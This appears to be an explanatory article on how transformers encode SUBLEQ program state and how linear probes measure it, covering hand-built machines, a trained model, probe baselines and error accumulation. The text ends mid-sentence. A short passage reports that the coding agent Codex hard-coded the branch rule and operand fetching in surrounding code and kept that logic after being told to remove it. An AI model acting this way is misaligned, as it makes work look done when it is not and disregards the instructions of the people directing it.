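# How transformers encode the intermediate state of a program, and whether weak encodings predict errors

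## What is program state, and what does it mean for a transformer to encode it linearly?

Program state is everything a machine needs to continue running a program: the values of all variables or memory cells, and the current point in the execution. An ordinary processor keeps this state in memory and registers, where an engineer can read it with a debugger. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has no registers. When it executes a program or predicts what the program will print, its intermediate results exist only in its internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers that nobody assigned a meaning.

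Researchers look for such results with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on a model's frozen internal vectors to predict a chosen quantity. The method is older than the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to studies of language that tested whether a simple classifier could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer of a network. Programs suit the method because an interpreter supplies the correct value of every quantity at every step.

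### One instruction, worked through

SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero", is a computer with a single instruction, which takes three addresses, a, b and c. The instruction subtracts mem[a], the content of cell a, from mem[b] and writes the result into cell b. If the result is zero or less, execution jumps to address c; otherwise it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program.

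In *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq*, Mazonka and Kolodin (2011) explain the machine with a nine-cell program. Instructions and data share memory, and each instruction takes three cells. The program counter is the address of the next instruction to execute, and here it starts at 0.

| | Program counter | Cell 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
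| Before the step | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After the step | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Since the program counter is 0, the machine reads a = 3, b = 4 and c = 6 from cells 0, 1 and 2. It then fetches 2 from cell 3 and 1 from cell 4. These are the operand values, the values an instruction takes from memory to compute with. The machine calculates 1 − 2 = −1 and writes the result to cell 4. Because −1 is not positive, the branch outcome (whether the conditional jump happens) is "taken", and the program counter becomes 6. If the difference had been positive, the program counter would have moved three cells on, to 3.

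Suppose a transformer is given the whole upper row and must output the whole lower row. The quantities in the step are then distributed as follows.

| Quantity | Value | In the input? | In the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 0 | yes | no, overwritten |
| Address a | 3 | yes, cell 0 | yes, cell 0 |
| Address b | 4 | yes, cell 1 | yes, cell 1 |
| Address c | 6 | yes, cell 2 | yes, cell 2 |
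| Operand value mem[a] | 2 | yes, cell 3 | yes, cell 3 |
| Operand value mem[b] | 1 | yes, cell 4 | no, overwritten |
| Difference | −1 | no | yes, cell 4 |
| Branch outcome | taken | no | no |
| Next program counter | 6 | only as address c | yes |

Strictly, only the branch outcome appears in neither row. The operand values do appear, but nothing in the input marks them as operands. The number 2 is in cell 3 whichever instruction is running, and it is an operand now only because the program counter points to cell 0 and cell 0 contains a 3. The next instruction takes its operands from a different cell. The first operand value therefore has no fixed place in the input, and a model has to find it by following two pointers.

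More quantities are hidden when a model skips steps. From the state in the lower row, the machine executes the instruction at cell 6, which subtracts cell 4 from itself and jumps to address 0. Cell 4 now contains 0 and the program counter is back at 0. Comparing only the starting state with the state two steps later, we see that cell 4 changed from 1 to 0 and the program counter is the same, but not that cell 4 held −1 and the program counter was 6 in between. When a language model has to give a program's final result without writing anything down, the intermediate values from many steps are hidden in this way.

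Two SUBLEQ transformers recur in this literature. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes one with hand-set weights, for a variant of the machine that stores instructions separately from data. *Can You Train a Computer?*, written later by dimitrisp, a co-author of that paper, describes one with trained weights. Its input has 33 positions, one for the program counter and 32 for memory cells, and a step changes only two of them, as in the example above.

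### The residual stream

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word; in the SUBLEQ example, it would be the program counter or the content of one cell. The network turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and brings in a weighted sum of information from them. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

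Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position on entry to layer l. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the MLP receives the sum of h(l) and the attention output, so it can use what attention has just fetched from other positions. In SUBLEQ, attention is needed to fetch an operand's value from another position, and once both operands are in the same vector, an MLP can compare them.

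This accumulating vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector into scores for the possible output tokens.

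If a transformer keeps track of the program counter and operand values while executing a program, it must carry them in this stream. People who build the network by hand decide where these values go. For instance, the transformer in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) copies the program counter into a reserved part of the stream and each operand into a designated slot. Training provides no such layout, and it gives no reason to expect one quantity per coordinate. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A search for program state therefore has to consider directions in the space, not just individual coordinates.

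### Linear encoding

A vector h encodes a numerical quantity linearly if there is a direction w and an offset b such that

w · h + b = the quantity

for every input in question, with the same w and b each time. (This b is an ordinary number and has nothing to do with the SUBLEQ address.) The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, so it measures how far h extends along w. For a quantity with a limited number of values, such as an address, the definition uses one direction and one offset per value, and the value with the highest score is the readout.

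As a two-dimensional example, let x = mem[a] and y = mem[b] be the operand values, and suppose that some layer produces the vector h = (x + y, x − y). In the step above, x = 2 and y = 1, so h = (3, 1). Neither coordinate equals x or y in general, but both values can be recovered with dot products. The dot product of h with the direction (½, ½) is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is x, and with (½, −½) it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is y. The same two directions work for any operand values.

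In the example, the direction (0, −1) also gives −1, the difference y − x, and thresholding that number at zero gives the branch outcome. Whenever one vector encodes both operand values linearly, a linear probe can recover the difference and the branch outcome from it, even if no layer has yet subtracted or compared anything. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) therefore takes a linear probe's success to show only that a simple readout can recover the quantity.

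The next program counter, by contrast, equals c if the machine takes the jump and the old program counter plus three if it does not. Suppose a vector encodes the old program counter, c and the branch outcome, each along its own direction. A linear readout gives c a fixed weight, but the correct weight is one when the machine jumps and zero when it does not. An accurate linear readout over varied programs therefore suggests that some layer has already selected the correct value. This makes the next program counter one of the more informative quantities in the table to probe for.

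"Linear" here means that a linear probe can tell the values of a concept apart. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes this from two stronger properties that are also called linear. The first is that changing a concept from one value to another moves the vector in a fixed direction, whatever else the input contains. The second is that the vector for a composite concept is the sum of the vectors for its parts.

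The claim that a transformer encodes program state linearly is narrower than the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features in general as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a vector's position along a direction as showing how salient the feature is in the input. The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, has known counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, and three other language models arrange the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral. When the days lie on a circle, no single direction gives the number of the day, but a separate direction for each day can still distinguish all seven. Results for operand values may also depend on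 whether the experimenter fits one direction for the number or a separate direction for each value.

### Present in the vector, but not linearly readable

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. If h = (p, q), where p and q are bits, then h determines their exclusive-or, but no linear classifier can compute it from h.

To see why, suppose that a classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and offset b outputs 1 when w₁p + w₂q + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. It must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It must output 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so neither b nor w₁ + w₂ + b is positive. But their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which therefore cannot be positive, a contradiction. Such a classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. A linear regression does worse. If the four cases are equally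 common, its best fit predicts ½ for all of them.

An MLP can make the exclusive-or linearly readable in one non-linear step, by computing the product pq and adding it to the stream as a third coordinate. The direction (1, 1, −2) then gives the exclusive-or exactly. A quantity can therefore be linearly unreadable at one layer and perfectly readable at the next, even though the earlier layer already contained the information needed to compute it.

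Whether a linear probe can recover a result may depend on the form in which the result is probed. SUBLEQ, an instruction that subtracts one integer from another, is an example. Giannou and colleagues store each integer as a string of bits. A linear probe on the bits of both operands can recover the difference as a number, because it is a weighted sum of those bits. A linear probe can't recover the lowest bit of the difference, because that bit is the exclusive-or of the operands' lowest bits, which is not a linear function. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vectors if one probed for the number and the other for its lowest bit.

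Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes instead had to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, which is an exclusive-or with the labels swapped. The first result looked like evidence against a linear encoding of the board, but it arose because the probes were trained to distinguish stones by color rather than by whose turn it was. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the test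 inputs.

### Weak encodings and errors

Linear probes recover most quantities only partially. The encoding strength of a quantity is how much better a linear probe recovers it on unseen inputs than suitable baselines do. Measuring this fairly is a separate problem. A quantity is weakly encoded if the model needs it in principle but a linear probe recovers it poorly at every layer and position tested.

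Weak encodings may cause errors because every layer begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream. A later layer can therefore read a linearly encoded operand value directly, but needs a non-linear step to decode an exclusive-or. There is an equally good reason to doubt that this matters, since MLPs perform non-linear steps all the time, and a quantity that a linear probe can't read may still be easy for the model to use. Experiments are needed to find out which parts of program state transformers encode weakly, and whether weak encodings predict errors, so that a poor readout of the branch outcome, for example, identifies the inputs on which the model gets the answer wrong.

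## What must a transformer compute to execute an instruction, and where does a trained one fail?

To execute one SUBLEQ instruction, a transformer has to fetch the instruction and its two operand values, subtract one value from the other, write the result into memory and choose the next program counter. Hand-built transformers show at which layer each of these quantities can appear, and a trained transformer's mistakes show which steps it does unreliably.

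### A SUBLEQ machine built by hand

Giannou and colleagues arrange the input as a grid of numbers in which each column is the vector at one position. Some columns hold memory cells, others hold instructions, and a few serve as a scratchpad. Most of the computation happens in the first scratchpad column, which starts with the program counter and to which successive layers add the other quantities. Every address and value is a string of bits, with +1 for a one and −1 for a zero.

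Each memory and instruction column also contains its own address in this code. A pointer to a column is a copy of that address, so attention can find the column by taking the dot product of the pointer with each column's address. The dot product of two k-bit addresses is k if they are identical and at most k − 2 otherwise. Attention converts these dot products into weights that add up to one, and multiplying the dot products by a large constant first puts nearly all the weight on the best match.

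There is one complication. The scratchpad column contains the pointer itself, so it matches the pointer just as well as the target column does, and each gets half the weight. Attention therefore returns the average of v, the old content of the scratchpad slot, and u, the value to fetch. The MLP in the same layer corrects this by adding twice the average to the slot and subtracting twice the old content:

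v + 2 · (v + u)/2 − 2v = u

The table follows the earlier example, where mem[a] is 2 and mem[b] is 1, with four bits per number.

| Stage | Operation | Result | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | One attention head follows the program counter | Addresses a, b and c | 1 |
| Fetch the operands | Two heads follow a and b | 0010 (2) and 0001 (1) | 1 |
| Subtract | MLPs flip the bits of 0010, add one, then add 0001 | 1111 (−1) | 3 |
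| Write | Attention matches b with a memory column | Cell b now holds 1111 | 1 |
| Branch | MLPs test the result and select an address | Branch outcome and next program counter | 3 |
| Clean up | An MLP rounds every bit | Exact values for the next step | 1 |

In the branch stage, an MLP sets a flag to 1 if the sign bit of the result is one or if all its bits are zero, and to 0 otherwise. This flag is the branch outcome. The network also computes the address of the following instruction, which is one column further on, because this machine gives each instruction a column of its own. It then has to choose between that address and c. If f is a bit of the following address and g is the corresponding bit of c, the selected bit is

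2 · ReLU(f − flag) + 2 · ReLU(g − (1 − flag)) − 1

where ReLU, the non-linear function in these MLPs, replaces negative numbers with zero. When the flag is 1, f − 1 is never positive, so the first term vanishes. The second term is 2 if g is +1 and 0 if g is −1, and subtracting 1 gives back g. When the flag is 0, the same reasoning gives f. In general, a linear readout can recover the next program counter only after this selection.

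The clean-up is necessary because attention never gives the other columns a weight of exactly zero, so each fetch leaves a small error. These errors could build up because the machine uses its output as the input for the next instruction. The last layer can completely remove each error as long as it is smaller than one half.

Even when every encoding is exact, as here, what a probe can read depends on the layer. After the second stage, a linear probe on the scratchpad column can read both operand values, and therefore the branch outcome, several layers before the flag exists. By the time the network has computed the flag, it has reused the rows that held mem[b], cleared those that held mem[a], and written the new value to cell b. A researcher who probed only the last layer would conclude that the machine never represents the old mem[b], although the subtraction requires it.

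Giannou and colleagues give the depth of this machine as nine layers, but the stages in their proof add up to ten. They note that the subtraction can use the MLP of the layer that fetches the operands, which probably explains the difference. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) gives the same construction ten layers but divides them differently, with two for fetching the operands and none for the clean-up. Neither paper reconciles the counts, but the operations are the same in both.

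### Other hand-built layouts

Turkcan's own machine executes 22 operations in eight layers. It needs only one layer for arithmetic because it rewrites every operation as a subtraction. For example, copying x becomes x − 0, and adding one becomes x − (−1). Each vector in the default version has 155 coordinates, and coordinates 84 to 93 hold the program counter. Separate coordinates hold the operands, and the machine clears them after the subtraction. The machine passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, including compiled C programs that run for up to 1,000 steps.

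To find one bit of the result in the single-layer subtraction, Turkcan takes the two operands from that bit downwards, ignoring the higher bits, and calculates their difference D. As D increases, the result bit switches between 0 and 1. For the lowest bit, D can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the result bit is 1, 0 and 1 respectively, which is the exclusive-or of the operands' lowest bits. A pair of ReLUs can produce one switch, since ReLU(D + 1) − ReLU(D) goes from 0 to 1 as D goes from −1 to 0, and three pairs produce the whole pattern. The lowest bit of the difference therefore becomes linearly readable only in the subtraction layer.

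In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) present a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. One of their programs is an interpreter for a less restricted version of SUBLEQ than the one Giannou and colleagues execute. The compiler uses a different encoding, in which a variable with a limited number of values gets one coordinate for each value. The coordinate for the current value is 1 and the rest are 0. A linear probe can therefore compute the answer to any yes-or-no question about a single such variable by adding up the coordinates of the values for which the answer is yes. Some of these answers are not linear when the variable is encoded in bits. For example, whether a number leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by four is the exclusive-or of its two lowest bits, which a linear probe cannot compute.

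These machines prove that a transformer can give every quantity in the instruction a clean linear encoding, but they are not evidence that training produces one. Giannou and colleagues point out that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how people train language models. Shaw and colleagues demonstrated the gap between what is possible and what training produces on a simpler task, deciding whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones.

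Shaw and colleagues compiled a parity program into a transformer. It goes along the sequence one position per layer and flips a stored bit whenever it meets a one. With relative position encodings, it works at any length. They also trained transformers on inputs and correct answers alone, using sequences of up to 20 bits, and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40. Every variant failed on sequences with more ones than any training example, as a model would if it counted the ones and looked up the answer for each count. They then trained the MLPs to reproduce the compiled program's intermediate values and compiled the remaining weights. This model generalised to the longer sequences, so the architecture can represent the step-by-step solution even though ordinary training did not find it.

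### A SUBLEQ transformer trained from examples

Training a transformer to execute SUBLEQ can fail even with unlimited examples, which an ordinary interpreter can supply by executing one instruction from any random state. According to dimitrisp, a student in his group tried for a couple of weeks and failed. Much later, he gave the task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and their first attempts at training failed too. Claude Code then set the weights by hand, which the instructions allowed, and produced a working machine with four layers.

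Dimitrisp and Claude Code collaborated on the attempt that succeeded. The evidence is a blog post with published code, a trained checkpoint and a demo, not a peer-reviewed paper. The transformer has 4.9 million parameters, six layers and 256-dimensional vectors. Each of its 32 memory cells holds an 8-bit number from −128 to 127. An earlier version used a separate token for each of about 65,000 integers. At dimitrisp's suggestion, Claude Code switched to single bytes, which reduced the vocabulary to 256 tokens and was arguably the main reason training worked.

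The other important change was to the loss, the penalty that training minimises. A step changes at most the program counter and cell b, so a model that simply copies its input gets at least 31 of 33 positions right, or 94%, without learning anything about SUBLEQ. It gets almost every complete state wrong, because the program counter nearly always changes. If all positions count equally, the program counter and cell b make up 6% of the loss. Claude Code multiplied their weight by 100, which raised their share to 200 parts in 231, or 87%.

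The model got every step right on about 3,700 states it had not seen in training. dimitrisp then ran it in a loop on programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots. More than 99.5% of roughly 800 runs gave the correct result. The longest correct run took 61 steps and computed the square root of 100. The training data included no complete program runs, but it did include individual steps from multiplication programs, so the states in these runs were not entirely unfamiliar.

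### How errors add up over a run

Because each step starts from the output of the last, one wrong cell can corrupt every later step. If a model executes each step correctly with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that it completes 61 steps without an error is p⁶¹. Each step requires 33 correct positions, so the full run requires 61 × 33 = 2,013 correct predictions.

| Accuracy per position | Accuracy per step | Chance of 61 correct steps |
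|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 99% | 54% |
| 99.997% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 99.9997% | 99.99% | 99.4% |

The 99% single-step accuracy that dimitrisp required of the agents would thus have been far too low for long programs. A perfect score on 3,700 states is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out rare errors. If those states are a fair sample, the true error rate could be as high as 0.08% per step at 95% confidence, which would put an error in about one 61-step run in twenty. The program runs suggest that the model does better. If all of them had been 61 steps long, a success rate of 99.5% would mean about one error in 12,000 steps. Many were presumably shorter, so the actual rate could be higher.

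Independence is only a rough assumption. The model is deterministic, so it either always fails on a given state or never does, and a program that loops keeps returning to similar states. A wrong cell is harmless if the program never uses it again, but it can also do damage long after the error. Program and data share the 32 cells, so the wrong number may be part of an instruction. If the model miscopies the cell that contains address a, a later step will correctly execute the corrupted instruction and fetch the wrong operand. Finding the original mistake requires comparing the run with an interpreter step by step.

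### Copy errors

dimitrisp found that almost every error was a copy error. The model got the changing positions right every time, but occasionally lost the value of a cell that should have stayed the same. The observation rests on few cases, at least as far as the program runs are concerned: a success rate above 99.5% leaves about four failures in 800.

This kind of error is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak encodings predict mistakes. If the model has written the correct result into cell b and the correct address into the program counter, it has almost certainly found the right operands and decided the branch correctly. There is no obvious reason why a probe for those quantities would do worse on the steps where an unrelated cell goes wrong. The error might instead depend on how well the model encodes the address of the cell to change. A model that located cell b imprecisely could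 write correctly to it and also disturb another cell, which would look like a failure to copy.

dimitrisp's explanation is that attention has to carry some 30 unchanged values at once, and that this takes width. In support, the post compares the successful model with one that had twice as many layers but vectors half as wide, and did much worse. The comparison does not isolate width, because the narrower model also had only half as many parameters. There is a more basic difficulty as well. The residual stream already contains each cell's value at the position where the model must output it, so attention does not need to fetch anything to leave a cell unchanged.

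The weighted loss is another possible cause. It weights an error in cell b 100 times as heavily as an error in an unchanged cell, and the 31 unchanged positions together account for 13% of the total weight. Eliminating the last few copy errors therefore reduces the loss very little. Retraining with a smaller weight late in training would be a simple test.

A different output format avoids most of the copying. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 59.5-million-parameter transformer trained to execute a small programming language by writing out each step. The model outputs only a local change, and ordinary software keeps the rest of the state. It made no errors in about 225,000 test steps, although Xu and colleagues trained only one such model. The hand-built transformer in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) likewise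 writes out only the changes to registers, memory cells and the program counter. Neither result shows that copying limits the SUBLEQ model, since the tasks and the networks differ in many other ways.

### Large numbers

Codex ran into a different problem. By its own diagnosis, it had essentially solved the branches, but its model still wrote wrong values when the numbers were large. It had chosen 24-bit integers, which range from about -8 million to 8 million. Codex produced 27 versions of the model over about 36 hours, and the best fell short of the 99% that dimitrisp required.

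The correct branches are weak evidence of what the transformer had learned. In the first round, Codex wrote the rule "jump if the result is zero or less" into the surrounding Python code, which passed the decision to the network. The code also fetched the instruction and both operand values before the transformer received its input. dimitrisp reports that hard-coded logic remained in the later versions, even after explicit instructions to remove it. The failure on large values is more informative because it occurred despite this help.

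dimitrisp says the comparison between Claude Code and Codex is confounded, so it doesn't show that Claude Code is the better researcher. Claude Code received specific suggestions, such as the switch to bytes, while Codex mostly received encouragement to keep trying. The size of the numbers may matter more than the agent or its prompts. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit operands, so a training set of ordinary size can include every subtraction the model will have to perform. For 24-bit operands there are about 280 trillion pairs. The smaller model could therefore achieve perfect arithmetic by memorising every subtraction, and its test results cannot show whether it learned a method that would work for larger numbers.

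## How is the strength of an encoding measured?

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure a network in many places without changing it. A probe's accuracy is easier to measure than to interpret. A probe that recovers the branch outcome with 75% accuracy may have found a strong encoding or none at all, depending on how often the program jumps and how well a linear classifier could predict the outcome from the input alone.

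### Training the probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a trained SUBLEQ transformer encodes mem[a]. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run many different programs on an ordinary interpreter and record the correct value of mem[a] at every step.
2. Give the transformer the same states and store its residual stream at every position, at the embedding and after each layer.
3. Divide the programs into a training, a validation and a test set, keeping all the steps of a program together.
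4. Fit one probe per layer and position on the training set, with several strengths of the penalty described below.
5. Use the validation set to choose the penalty, and also the layer and position if only the best probe matters.
6. Score the chosen probe on the test set, once.

All steps of a program need to stay in the same set, either training or test, because consecutive steps share nearly all of their memory. Otherwise, the probe could identify the program and predict its usual answer.

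The validation set matters because the best of several hundred test scores is partly luck. With 33 positions, six layers and the embedding, dimitrisp's transformer produces 33 × 7 = 231 vectors per step, which means 231 probes per quantity. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a similar grid for a language model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. With three inputs, it has 12 positions, 4 depths and 6 quantities, or 288 probes in total.

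*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) follows a strict version of the procedure. It divides 8,192 examples into 4,096 for training, 2,048 for validation and 2,048 for testing, tries 23 penalties and uses the test set once. With less data, researchers can use nested cross-validation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this with 444 programming tasks. It sets aside a fifth of the tasks for testing, chooses the layer and penalty by repeatedly dividing the rest into training and validation sets, and repeats the process for 50 random splits.

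For a quantity with K possible values, the probe is a logistic regression:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each value, and softmax turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p(correct value) + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of examples, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so there are no poor local minima in which training could get stuck. For a number z, the probe is a ridge regression, which minimises

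Σ (w · h + b − z)² + λ‖w‖²

The regression includes a penalty because the vectors have many coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, each vector has 4,096. With 8,000 examples, a regression without a penalty would explain about half the variance of a random target on the training data, since 4,096/7,999 is 0.51.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a less familiar problem. They break the vectors down into uncorrelated directions, and show that ridge regression gives each direction the weight

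covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the target. Another has a standard deviation of 0.001 and no relation to the target, but its sample covariance with the target will typically be about 0.00001 by chance. Without a penalty, the useful direction gets a weight of 0.9 and the useless one gets a weight of 10. With a penalty of λ = 100, the weights are 0.89 and 0.001.

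Even a probe that predicts well may find a direction the model doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, and the probe without a penalty had the smallest error on the data used to fit it. But altering the model's vectors along that probe's direction brought the model's answers no closer to the intended decade than leaving the vectors alone. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of causal test to choose λ, the strength of the penalty.

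### Accuracy, R² and AUC

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the probe gives the right value. It suits addresses and branch outcomes. For numbers, most papers report

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where ẑ is the probe's prediction and z̄ is the mean. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. On unseen data R² can be negative, which means that the probe does worse than the mean.

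Even a high R² can leave errors far too large for executing a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports that a numerical difference the model needs for its answer becomes readable after the seventh layer, with an R² above 0.8. If the quantity were an 8-bit operand with all 256 values equally common, its standard deviation would be 74, and an R² of 0.8 would correspond to a typical error of 33. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error would still be 7. That precision may be enough to decide most branches, but it is not enough for addresses, since an address that is off by one points to the wrong cell.

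AUC ("area under the curve") applies to yes-or-no quantities. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" example than to a randomly chosen "no" example. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the threshold at which the probe switches from "no" to "yes" or on how common each answer is.

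An example with invented figures shows how raw accuracy can mislead. One probe recovers the next program counter, which has 32 possible values, with 40% accuracy, and another recovers the branch outcome with 75%. The machine jumps in 30% of steps, so always answering "not taken" is right 70% of the time. If the 32 addresses are equally common, always naming the same one is right 3.1% of the time. The share of the baseline's errors that a probe eliminates is

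(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is 38% for the program counter and 17% for the branch outcome, so the program counter probe has found more despite its lower accuracy. The branch result might be due to chance. With 200 independent test steps, the standard error of its accuracy would be three percentage points, and it is probably larger here because steps from the same program are not independent.

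However, 40% is poor compared with a stricter baseline that always adds three to the old program counter. This rule gives the correct next address at least 70% of the time, because the machine does not jump in 70% of steps.

### What each baseline catches

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, as in the example above, shows whether uneven classes could explain the score. Other baselines catch less obvious mistakes.

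The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. No probe can predict shuffled labels on unseen data better than chance, so a higher score points to a mistake in the procedure, such as scoring on the training data or picking the best of 231 probes on the test set. This control doesn't show how the probe succeeds with the real labels.

Control tasks test how well a probe can learn by memorisation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, it also trained probes to predict random tags. Each word in the vocabulary had one tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could only learn the tags by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

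A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy could easily be due to memorisation. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

Control tasks can be misleading when applied to program state. If each of the 32 program counter values gets a random label and all 32 values occur in the training data, a linear probe on a vector that clearly encodes the program counter can learn every label and score 100%. Selectivity would then be low because the encoding is good. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues more generally that fixed random labels can make the control task trivial, because the best strategy is pure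 memorisation.

A control can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states from the same position one random label, to measure how well a probe can recover the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In SUBLEQ, the same design could show whether a probe recovers the branch outcome or only how many steps the program has run, since the step count could predict the outcome in loops that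 jump back ten times and then exit.

Researchers can probe an untrained network to avoid crediting training with something the architecture provides. A layer with random weights still computes non-linear functions of its input, and some of them are useful. Alain and Bengio tested a small image classifier on handwritten digits and found that passing the images through untrained layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

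*Represented Is Not Computed* found that probes can sometimes recover the intermediate values of an arithmetic problem almost as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones. The transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and output the digit of N at that position in base B. The formula for the answer contains the intermediate values Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ, which probes recovered from the trained networks with R² values of 1.00 and 0.96. For N/Bᴰ, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one.

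The same paper fits a linear regression on N, B and D alone. It reaches an R² of 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for N/Bᴰ, so the input accounts for only part of the result. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026), a blog post, illustrates this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. A probe for whether an adjective was positive or negative scored 100% on the input embedding, before any layer had run. Leung then used phrases like "not terrible", where the label is the exclusive-or of the adjective's polarity and the negation. On these, accuracy was exactly 50% at the embedding and reached 100% by layer 8. The test sets had only 48 and 64 prompts, but a rise from 50% to 100% is too large to be noise.

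Some shortcuts rely on a single measurable property, which researchers can remove from the vectors a probe reads. Di Cicco's probe predicts whether Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, will solve a programming task, using the vector at the last token of the prompt. The probe could be relying on prompt length, since longer tasks may be harder. To test this, Di Cicco uses the training data to fit a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the vector from prompt length, then subtracts the prediction. The AUC falls only from 0.881 to 0.842, while prompt length alone gives 0.657. Subtraction removes only the linear effect of length, but Di Cicco also fits three non-linear models that predict success from length alone, and none does better than 0.657. Length therefore can't explain most of the result, though other signs of difficulty, such as the topic of the task, might.

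A non-linear probe can test whether a quantity that a linear probe misses is nevertheless present. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. However, a non-linear probe may compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the transformer's activations. The complete input state of a SUBLEQ machine determines the next program counter, so a sufficiently powerful probe with access to all of that state could learn to execute the instruction. Its success would then not show that the transformer had computed the next program counter.

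### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to learn the readout. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the model's vectors, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using the vectors. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label at 50% costs one bit and a label at 99% about 0.014 bits. The total is

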